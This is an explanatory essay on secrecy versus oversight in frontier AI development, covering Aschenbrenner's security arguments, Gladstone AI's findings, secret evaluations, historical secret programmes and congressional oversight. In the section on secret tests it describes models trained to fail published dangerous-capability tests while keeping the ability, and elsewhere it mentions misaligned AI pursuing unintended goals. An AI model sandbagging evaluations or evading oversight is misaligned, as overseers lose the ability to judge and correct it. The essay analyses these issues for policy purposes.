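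The Commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the top priority in defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The measures didn't include secrecy. In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, compared it to both the Apollo moon programme and the atomic bomb. An article in Lawfare argued that Apollo was the better template, because competition over AGI would involve all of society. The Apollo moon landing was broadcast live, so someone can want the United States to be first without wanting the work hidden.

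When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". That addresses who should have AGI, but it doesn't help if nobody can control it. He also thought the United States should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead, so on his view a rival's secrecy is a reason to hurry.

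In January 2025, *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper arguing against an AI race, judged that the recommendation had not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy. In its next annual report, the Commission predicted that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that this time the Commission put a high-priority recommendation on the technology race, including AI, in a classified annex. The public therefore can't tell whether the Commission now wants a secret programme.

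### What a rival could copy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for secrecy in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought superintelligence could well arrive before 2030 and would probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He considered "a lead of months potentially decisive in military conflict".

In his essay *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner separates two things a spy could steal. The first is a model's weights. A thief who copies them has the finished product without the years of work or the cost of training, and can strip out the safety measures. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could run many copies of it to build better models and erase an American lead of years.

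The second is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the research methods that let a developer get more from the same hardware. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, so a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having about ten times as much hardware. He thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's improvements in methods would cancel the benefit.

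Until about 2022, AI companies published most of these methods. Aschenbrenner thought that because they had since stopped publishing them, a few American firms could get far ahead if they prevented leaks. He believed they could do so, since Wall Street trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He also guessed that only dozens of people at an AI company need the details of any one breakthrough.

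Aschenbrenner uses an example from nuclear physics to show the harm that publication can do. In autumn 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. A few months later, Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got it wrong, with no published figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain, and Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the project. Secrecy may have mattered less than he suggests. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could explain Bothe's result, but the army's weapons office still preferred heavy water because it thought pure graphite would cost too much.

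Aschenbrenner also argues that safety requires secrecy. A country with a secure lead of a year or two could spend six months checking that a new system was under control. With a lead of only a month or two, it would face great pressure to skip the checks. And if a rival had already stolen the weights, a careful developer would not protect anyone by pausing.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in "Situational Awareness" that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce a theft.

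### Why the state

Companies could fix much of this themselves, but Aschenbrenner doubted that they could resist a foreign intelligence service that made stealing their weights its top priority. A security expert he consulted thought that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10 percent. In such a project, researchers would work under constant monitoring in sealed rooms built for secret material, and the data centres would have no outside connections and be protected as heavily as military bases. Only a government can vet employees as intensively as this requires or threaten them with prison for leaking.

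In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner also argues for state control on the grounds that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. "Imagine if Elon Musk had final command of the nuclear arsenal", he writes. He would rather rely on courts, Congress and a military trained to refuse illegal orders. This argument supports public authority over AI but doesn't require secrecy, and it depends on those institutions knowing what the project is doing.

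Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, probably a joint venture with the AI companies, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive", although he also calls the project "the only sane one" of the available options. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the forecast makes the dangerous race it describes more likely, because it leads governments to treat AI as a matter of national survival. In late 2026, the forecast could still come true, but the Pentagon was buying from several competing companies that remained separate.

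Strict security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown would be worthwhile for the country, because 90% of the pace with the secrets safe is better than full speed with everything stolen. But a company that accepted the delay alone might fall behind its competitors, so he doesn't expect companies to volunteer. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow safety research "a lot", along with work on capabilities. Neither source measures the delay. If the post is right, secrecy would use up some of the time that Aschenbrenner wants it to provide.

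### What Gladstone AI found

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, spent a year studying how a government project might work. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data centre builders, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading AI companies. In November 2024, they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators and asked them how they would attack it.

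One operator described a way to destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, and the $2 billion facility could be out of action throughout. Simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Weaknesses in the supply chain are harder to fix. Most electrical substations contain Chinese-made parts that could hide a back door. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server and keep running when it is switched off. A government project that bought the same equipment would have the same weaknesses, and moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

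Harris and Harris call the leading AI companies "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese spies have got in. They cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but these don't show that theft has happened at every leading company. For the broader claim, they rely on unnamed interviewees, many of them from professions that look for threats. They also blacked out passages of the public version and randomised the length of the gaps, so readers can't check some of the most alarming details.

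The Harrises' investigation also found that the US government knew too little about American AI companies. A former researcher told them that companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials. Chinese agencies spy on American firms while American agencies don't, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more than the US government about a new model. The Harrises write that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose".

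They propose testing security on small clusters of chips before building at full scale, bringing experienced saboteurs into the design of data centres, and making critical parts in the United States. Since perfect protection is impossible, they want security good enough that the government could identify an attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. They also want the project to disrupt rival projects abroad. But they ask for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence alone, and for a way for the public to eventually share in the benefits. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests more detailed rules, including mandatory reports when training passes set amounts of computing power, protected channels for dissent, and emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders could trigger.

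Companies might reach the same level of protection without a government takeover. A speaker in the talk *Security*, hosted by the research group FAR.AI, described an industry-wide task force of about 40 people that aims to make this possible within three years. Its target is Security Level 5, the research institute RAND's standard for resisting the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

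### Secret tests

A narrower argument is that governments should keep secret only the tests they give to AI models. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may repeat the answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model could answer half of a test's 200 questions without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to 60. It will get those 60 right and half of the other 140, for a score of 65% instead of 50%.

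A developer would want a low score on tests for dangerous abilities, and could train the model to refuse or fail the published questions while leaving the ability intact. The questions may also reveal sensitive information. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has to cover the difficult steps, so anyone who reads it can learn what those steps are. A test for breaking into a particular kind of military network reveals which networks the government is worried about.

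This is a good reason to keep the test's questions secret, but not everything else about it. Many examination boards keep a paper secret until the day of the exam and later publish the marks. A government could likewise publish its general method, the error rate and the result while letting only a small group see the questions. The result can also be sensitive, because a high score on an attack test reveals a capability. Officials would then have reason to withhold that score, but not the scores of every model they test.

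### Risky ideas in secret institutions

Secrecy may also help a government invent things. Secretive agencies have produced some radical inventions, although most research on innovation favours organisations whose staff share ideas freely. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that internal secrecy, in which researchers hide work from colleagues and superiors, helped these agencies innovate. This is distinct from secrecy towards foreign rivals.

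They explain this with a game between a researcher and a manager who want the same things. An idea needs a pilot study before anyone will put it into use. Each step does political damage, such as a scandal or an accusation of waste. Whoever authorises the step suffers all of the damage, while the other person, who can plead ignorance, suffers only a share, x. Let k be the damage from the pilot and c the damage from the finished product. Let λ be the chance that the pilot persuades the manager to go ahead, and V the average benefit if it does.

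In an open institution, the manager must authorise both the pilot and the product, and so expects λ(V − c) − k from the pilot. In a secret one, the researcher can run the pilot alone and needs the manager to authorise only the product, so the researcher expects λ(V − xc) − k. The second amount is larger, so the secret institution will try some ideas that the open one will not.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 10, c is 6, k is 2, x is a quarter and λ is 0.3. If the researcher asks permission, the manager expects 0.3 × 4 − 2 = −0.8 and refuses. If the researcher goes ahead in secret, the researcher expects 0.3 × 8.5 − 2 = 0.55. The manager also expects to gain, by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, because ignorance cuts the manager's share of the pilot's cost to a quarter. A manager who investigated would have to either take responsibility for the work or stop it, and would stop it and gain nothing. The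 manager therefore doesn't investigate, even if doing so is free. The model predicts that secret institutions will abandon more of their projects, but that the surviving projects will include some very large successes.

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, is cited as a case that favours secrecy. In the mid-1950s, Air Force officers wanted a satellite to photograph the Soviet Union, but no satellite had yet reached orbit. Their programme was classified, but it was not kept secret within the government. Its managers reported the details to Congress, and Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, forbade even mock-ups without his approval. Quarles was under pressure to cut spending, and a spy satellite conflicted with President Eisenhower's public policy of "space for peace". He never approved a serious development programme.

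Colonel Frederic Oder then devised a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had cancelled the satellite in favour of a scientific one, and the CIA, whose director could spend money without receipts, would secretly restart it. Eisenhower apparently approved CORONA in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope. In August 1960, after a string of failures, CORONA's first successful film capsule brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all earlier spy plane flights combined.

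The case fits the theory imperfectly. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before Eisenhower approved the project, and showed everyone that satellites worked. Joseph and Poznansky accept that this changed officials' minds, and they treat the later period as effectively a separate case. The Air Force's refusal is good evidence that an open institution can reject a valuable idea, but it is harder to argue that the idea still needed secrecy after Sputnik.

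The other case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China already had one. In April 1953, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge, with a budget of $300,000 that was exempt from the normal financial controls. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. In one operation, sex workers brought men to a safe house in San Francisco, where CIA staff drugged and watched them. The programme also experimented on prisoners overseas.

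Dulles passed up chances to find out more. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the army, died in a fall from a hotel window shortly after CIA staff secretly gave him LSD. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter but did not formally reprimand him. One senior official had warned that a reprimand would hinder "the spirit of initiative and enthusiasm". The investigators did not widen their inquiry to the rest of the programme. After about a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. He later destroyed the files on the verbal order of Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director.

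The obvious objection is that the same freedom produced both programmes. Joseph and Poznansky agree, and their theory predicts it. Managers who don't ask questions will miss the abuses along with the good ideas. The two suggest Congress may tolerate this because it wants the inventions, or because closer oversight would help foreign spies. They think the best course may be to "maintain a diversity of institutions" rather than keep everything secret, and suggest looking for ways to combine secrecy early in a project with openness later.

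The model also leaves out harm to the victims. The term k covers only the harm a scandal would do to the people in charge, so they risk little by approving an experiment that nobody is likely to discover, however much it hurts its subjects. The model therefore explains why officials allowed both the satellite and the drugging, but not whether the satellite was worth the drugging.

The theory gives limited support to secret AI projects. It concerns public officials who avoid risk because they fear blame, whereas investors give AI companies billions of dollars for uncertain research and reward them for doing it. To gain the advantage that the theory describes, a programme would also have to keep some of its own overseers ignorant. A programme that hid its work from China but reported it fully to managers and Congress would lack that advantage, like the Air Force satellite.

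### Security by obscurity

Security researchers have an older objection to relying on secrecy. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how the system works. Only the key, which users can easily change, should need to be secret. Engineers call the opposite approach "security by obscurity", where a system is safe only until someone discovers its design. Fewer outsiders can test a hidden design, so its flaws also last longer. The German navy let its own signals staff decide whether Enigma was secure, and they repeatedly concluded, wrongly, that it was.

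A defender of secret AI can reply that a model's weights are like a cipher's key, which Kerckhoffs agreed should stay secret even if the rest of the system is public. Whoever holds the weights can use the model, just as whoever holds the key can read the message. The architecture and general training method are more like the cipher's design, so a company could publish them and still keep the weights secret.

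The comparison between model weights and cryptographic keys is right about what to guard, but it understates how hard it is to recover from a theft. A user can replace a lost key in minutes and make the old one useless, but a developer can't cancel stolen weights, which keep working even after the developer trains a better model. A key is also short enough that its owner can keep it in a single protected device, while a company has to load weights onto many servers to serve its customers. The large size of the weights does make them harder to smuggle out unnoticed. Overall, these differences make the case for guarding weights stronger than the case for guarding an ordinary key.

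Aschenbrenner wants to hide research methods too, but they fit the comparison less well because they are closer to the design that Kerckhoffs expected the enemy to learn. Aschenbrenner's aim, though, is to keep a head start rather than to prevent a break-in, and a head start can be worth having even if it lasts only a year. The objection to security through obscurity applies most strongly to secret safeguards, such as the filters meant to stop a model from helping with an attack. If a filter works only because nobody outside has examined it, the first determined attacker may find a flaw that a friendly tester would have reported.

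## The case for oversight by people inside the secret

Many people who accept the need for secrecy think a government may hide a capability from its rivals and the public, provided that independent people with clearances can see everything and have the power to act on it. These overseers can be legislators, inspectors, judges or auditors. Their work need not expose the secret, since a tester can examine a secret filter without publishing what it blocks, and an inspector can read a secret file without showing it to a newspaper. Because this position accepts most of the case for secrecy, its opponents mainly dispute whether anyone really sees everything, and what overseers can do about what they see.

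### Disclosure later

The political scientist Michael Colaresi set out the theory in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). Officials who can hide information from a rival can also hide it from citizens, who then can't tell a necessary secret from one that hides corruption or incompetence. Colaresi's answer is retrospective oversight, in which officials keep the secret now but institutions outside the executive can open the files later. This relies on freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislatures with investigative powers, and a free press. If officials expect exposure, they should behave better, and the public can more safely support a policy without knowing its details.

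Disclosure has to come soon enough to hurt the people responsible. Suppose a minister would gain 10 by hiding a blunder and lose 50 if it came out. A one-in-four chance of exposure makes the expected loss 12.5, which is enough to deter the minister. If the files will open only after the minister retires, the loss from exposure might be 25. With the same chance of exposure, the expected loss falls to 6.25, which is less than the gain from hiding the blunder.

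In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) tested whether oversight weakens a country abroad. He used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of contestants from their wins and losses. Democracies with effective national security oversight won more of their international disputes than democracies without it, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies. This is evidence against the claim that oversight seriously weakens a state, but well-run countries may have both better oversight and better armies.

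The middle step of the argument is also uncertain. *Democracy Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis*, a later research note, pointed out that Colaresi's results did not show that democracies with this kind of oversight can keep more secrets. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, observed that such bodies mostly examine surveillance of a state's own citizens and rarely look at foreign policy. In *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (Good Authority, 2014), the political scientist Tobias Gibson objected that Congress needs to vet secret actions when they happen.

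### Leaks as the last check

The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more pessimistic, arguing that Congress can't regulate secret programmes on its own initiative because it depends on the executive for information about them. He also defends executive privilege, the president's claimed right to withhold some information from Congress. A president may have a good reason to hide a delicate negotiation from a committee member who might talk about it.

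Sagar argues in the introduction to *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that letting a court or expert panel decide what Congress may see would fail for three reasons. The panel would need enough political knowledge to distinguish a cover-up from a diplomatic manoeuvre. It would have to weigh the danger of a leak against the value of an informed Congress, and there is no neutral way to do that. Political factions would also try to capture it, and the public could not tell whether they had succeeded because its hearings would be closed. Sagar thinks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears US government requests for surveillance, is evidence for this. When Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, people learned that the court had approved the agency's operations. Its approval did not reassure critics, who began to question the court as well.

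In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar concludes that unauthorised disclosures are the main way citizens and legislators learn of hidden wrongdoing. Manosevitz, who reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, largely agrees with Sagar that Congress investigates well once somebody has leaked something.

Aftergood (2014), in a review also titled *Secrets and Leaks*, thinks Sagar gives up on official channels too soon. From 1996 to 2012, a US government panel that reviews classification decisions overturned the agency's decision completely in 27% of its cases and partly in another 41%. Officials inside the executive evidently contradict each other. But somebody has to know that a document exists before asking the panel to release it, so Sagar's worry about programmes nobody outside has heard of remains.

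### What overseers can see and demand

Existing bodies differ in who controls their information and in what they can force officials to hand over.

| Body | Who chooses what it sees | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Mostly the agencies, which decide what they must report | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
| "Gang of Eight" congressional leaders | The president | Little as a group, since members' powers come from their committees |
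| US inspectors general | The inspector, within one agency | Agency records, and documents from contractors |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The government, through its applications | More information before it approves a request |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The agencies and ministers | Either the information or notice that a minister has refused it |

US law requires the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". But each agency determines which of its activities are reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Examples of reportable activities include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. That ought to cover an AI model that breaks into networks in a new way, but an agency that saw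 the model as a tool for faster analysis might decide it had nothing to report.

The rules are stricter for covert action, an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve it in a written "finding" and notify the committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can notify only the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. After 180 days, the president must show the finding to the full committees or explain why access is still restricted. Agencies sometimes brief only four committee leaders about other sensitive intelligence work, though no statute provides for this.

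The armed forces and the CIA answer to different committees. The covert action rules exempt "traditional military activities", a term that Congress has never defined in law. So a military cyber unit and the CIA could use the same AI model for similar work and report it to different people at different times.

Inspectors general have more freedom to investigate on their own. They work inside an agency, but the Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to its records and lets them take complaints from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector reports to Congress twice a year, and most of each report becomes public. However, the defense secretary can halt an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. Presidents can also remove inspectors, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025.

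Judges usually see only the cases that somebody brings. The surveillance court normally hears only from the government, though it can ask an outside lawyer to argue the other side. Ordinary courts can order an agency to produce classified records for a judge to read in private, as in two cases Aftergood found under way in 2014, but more often they defer to the executive.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and the houses appoint them. They set their own agenda and routinely read highly classified material. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the head of an intelligence agency can't refuse the committee's requests for information. Only a secretary of state can, either because the information is sensitive and national security requires withholding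 it, or because it is the kind of information the minister would properly keep from an ordinary parliamentary committee. The second ground isn't limited to national security. The committee learns of any refusal. It has weaker rights to information about operations still in progress, where it generally depends on what the government volunteers or asks it to examine.

### What Congress knew about stealth aircraft

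Stealth research was not secret at first. In the late 1960s, engineers at the aircraft company Northrop used translated Soviet journals in which Pyotr Ufimtsev had explained how edges scatter radar waves. Their own early work was unclassified, and the US Air Force passed it to their competitor Lockheed. In 1977 the Pentagon classified the research. Under its rules, officials were supposed to classify research only if it was a significant breakthrough unknown to other countries, and William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, insisted that stealth qualified. Stealth became a special access programme. According to *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026), only eight members of Congress knew about it, all from the committees that authorise and fund defence.

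In late spring 1980, Perry expanded access to more than a hundred members and officials of Congress, who were then debating a new bomber. Many of them suspected that the administration was exaggerating the technology and had political reasons for the briefings, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time. After leaks in the press that August, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the programme. He credited three years of secrecy to the "relatively few people" in the executive and Congress who had known, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown’s “Invisible” Aircraft*. The Pentagon had kept the programme from most of Congress, but defense officials afterwards admitted that they had briefed the editor of the *Armed Forces Journal* before Brown's news conference, according to *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details*, a newspaper article in the CIA's files.

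The cost of the B-2 stealth bomber stayed secret for much longer. Senator John Glenn warned Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that withholding it was "eroding congressional support for the program". In 1986 Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, asked for basic figures, and Weinberger released some of them. Congress then required further disclosures by law. The Air Force eventually got about 20 aircraft for a total of $44.7 billion, more than $2 billion each.

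Congress also made reporting permanent. Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section, the defence secretary must send the defence committees a report each March with the money requested for these programmes and a description and milestones for each one. A new programme can't begin until the committees have been notified. The section lets the secretary omit details that would harm national security, but the chairman and senior minority member of each committee must still receive them. There are four defence committees, so these details can again be limited to as few as eight members of Congress.

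The case gives some support to both Colaresi and Sagar. Members of Congress got the cost figures without revealing how the aircraft evaded radar. But they pressed hardest after the leaks of 1980, and Collier gives reporters much of the credit. Congress also had an advantage it may lack with AI. A bomber needs a factory and years of funding, so somebody has to ask for the money. An agency could start using a model for a sensitive new purpose under an existing software contract, without creating anything that looks like a new programme.

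### The double black box

Suppose a model flags a van in drone footage, a commander orders a strike, and the van turns out to have been carrying a family. An inspector with a security clearance can read the order and interview the commander. To find out why the model flagged the van, the inspector would also need the model's test results, information about its training data and someone who could interpret them, and even then might not find a clear answer.

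In the Just Security essay on this "double black box" problem, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that oversight should establish whether officials acted lawfully and effectively, who was responsible, and how they justified the decision. AI makes each of these harder. For example, officials could previously refuse to explain a decision because it was classified, but now they may be unable to explain it even to someone with a clearance.

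Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute. Such a law would presumably require senior approval for certain uses and prompt notice to Congress. If Congress can't agree on that, Deeks thinks it should at least require regular reports, as it already does for offensive cyber operations. Reporting to Congress would change current policy considerably, since reports under NSPM-11 go only to White House officials. Deeks also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Inside the executive branch, lawyers would give early advice on whether to use a model at all, and several agencies would review high-risk tools together.

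Gibson's objection to new CIA oversight bodies also applies to the joint committee. Oversight takes work, and when more bodies share it, each has more reason to leave it to the others. A new committee's responsibilities would need to be clear enough that the intelligence and defence committees could not assume someone else was doing their work.

Deeks would also rely on less traditional overseers, including allied governments and technology companies. Allies may learn about American AI tools during joint operations, and can set conditions on their cooperation. Companies know how their models work and can refuse certain uses. Anthropic tried to refuse some uses in early 2026, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A company's objections may therefore restrain an agency only while the agency has no other supplier.

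### Models that the government has not seen

Sometimes the government needs to oversee a company's secrets. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public models. The institute worries that a foreign state could steal such a model and use it against American networks before the government had seen the model and strengthened the networks' defences. Employees could also misuse it.

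The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, so it can miss a model with no planned release. The order also provides for discussions about whether models "under development" qualify, but the institute thinks it is unclear whether this includes testing them. Export controls left a similar gap. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls, since lifted, covered only those two models and not a successor to Mythos that had reportedly finished training by the end of the month. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the institute believes the government cannot see its work.

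The institute proposes three alternatives. The first would extend the voluntary testing system to undisclosed models. Officials might manage this by interpreting the existing order broadly, but a company could still decline. The second would require leading companies to give agencies access as soon as a model matched or exceeded the best one they already had, as measured by the government's classified cyber tests. This would stop a developer from avoiding review by promising not to release a model. The third would have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the abilities and security weaknesses of their best internal models and the computing power they devote to them. Reporting would be less intrusive, but it would raise the same problem Sagar describes, because officials would depend on what the company chose to tell them.

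Required access seems the strongest of the three, because officials could test a company's claims themselves. But all three would mainly inform executive agencies, including the NSA, and an agency that wants to use a model for hacking isn't an independent judge of whether it should. Congress would learn nothing unless it also had a right to the results. The trigger covers only cyber abilities at first, although the institute wants similar tests for biological weapons and other dangers later.

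### Oversight of a single government project

If the government took over AGI development, outside companies would no longer provide even a partial check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes a civilian-led board with technical experts as full members. An act of Congress would empower the board to forbid the project to train a larger model or use a new one internally. Before each major step, staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

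Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear energy during the Manhattan Project. Four physicists advised the committee, but they weren't full members and their recommendations weren't binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites, is a closer model. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Department of Energy must give the board access and answer its recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AGI board would have the final word on technical safety.

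The proposal adds a special inspector general with AI expertise, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. That team would not manage the project, so it would have less reason to produce a reassuring estimate. Workers who disagreed with managers could take their case to a panel through a representative, anonymously if necessary. Whistleblower law might also need to change. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about what an AI system might do. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

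These safeguards deal mainly with accidents and loss of control. The board would stay out of strategic decisions as far as possible, so it might certify a model as safe without asking whether officials planned to use it for illegal surveillance. Courts, inspectors and congressional committees would still have to check for that kind of misuse.

### Too few experts, and little freedom to speak

The practical objection to cleared oversight is that the overseers have far fewer resources than the agencies they oversee. *Championing Responsible National Security Policy*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compares Congress's budget of roughly $5 billion, which covers its work across the whole government, with an intelligence budget request of $85 billion. In Britain, the Cabinet Office cut the staff allocation of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) from 15.1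 full-time posts to 9 for 2024–25, although the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The ISC's *Press Notice* (2025) says this left the committee unable at times to do its legal duties. The Cabinet Office controls the committee's staff and budget, even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. The ISC (2025) argues that an overseer should not "sit within, and be beholden to" an organisation it oversees.

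A government can fix staffing if it wants to. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in April that the department had agreed to the increase the committee requested. Technical experts are harder to hire, because AI companies want the same people, and a centralised project might recruit most of those who remained. That is a reason to set up the expert body before such a project begins.

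Overseers who understand a problem may be unable to tell the public. From 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the government was secretly stretching a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain how. The public learned how from Edward Snowden in 2013. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee negotiates with the agencies over which passages to remove from a report, and the prime minister must approve the report before publication. The committee's report on Russian interference was due in March 2019 but came out only after that December's election. The delay seemed to be caused by the committee's conclusions rather than by any secrets in the report, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*.

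Defenders of the system can reply that an overseer doesn't always need publicity. Congress can cut a programme's funding. The ISC used its private knowledge to improve the National Security Act 2023. The original bill would have automatically exempted the intelligence services from liability for helping with certain crimes abroad, but the committee pressed for a narrower legal defence, and Parliament agreed. Overseers can also fight for the release of a single fact, as Aspin did with the cost of the B-2. For a classified AI model, that fact might be its error rate. None of this helps, though, when most of the legislature supports the programme or when the overseers don't know the important facts.

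The remaining check is a leak, which, according to Aftergood's summary, Sagar considers justified only if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, doesn't disproportionately endanger the public, and discloses no more than necessary. He also thinks leakers should normally give their names, except when they expose gross wrongdoing. An engineer could meet these conditions by releasing a memo proving that managers had illegally hidden a failed safety test, but almost certainly not by releasing the model's weights. Sagar calls his conclusion "bitter medicine", because the public can't be sure which leaks to believe. The security that Aschenbrenner wants for an AGI project, with constant monitoring and prison for leakers, would also make justified leaks rarer, so the project would need stronger internal overseers than the NSA or the stealth programmes had.

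## The case against developing the most advanced AI in secret

Overseers with security clearances can check a secret project only if its managers let in enough people who understand it. Opponents of secret AI development doubt that managers will, and they don't think a handful of insiders can judge whether a very capable system is safe. They also don't trust anyone, including a well-meaning government, to hold such a system without the public's knowledge. Most of them would still keep the model weights secure, but they object to hiding what the best models can do, how their developers use them, and the reasons for believing they are safe.

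Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that AGI may come soon and that very few people will know when it does. He thinks a group that small will probably fail to notice if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If the AI does work as intended, the same group will have enormous power and nobody to check it.

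### How soon, and how few

Kokotajlo sees a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030, even by his strict standard of matching the best humans at every task. His group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this up from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group has since shortened its forecasts again.

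Events have mostly supported him here. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematics may make AI look more capable than it is in general, because a computer can check a proof and few other kinds of work offer such a clear test. But AGI by 2030 is harder to dismiss now than when Kokotajlo wrote.

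Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a major new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to hold AGI back for longer, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown, and because they will need fewer human researchers who might talk. He compares this secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project, whose managers hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

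The evidence on this premise is mixed. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced it on April 7, after a leak. That six-week gap is well short of three months, but outsiders cannot count the models that stayed hidden for longer. More than two dozen people described the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills, so neither company seems able to keep a large secret for long. But Mills's sources could only say that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and readers had no way to test that or to learn what the models were doing. Some people at both companies also want to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. If they win that debate, the public may know little more than that a powerful model exists.

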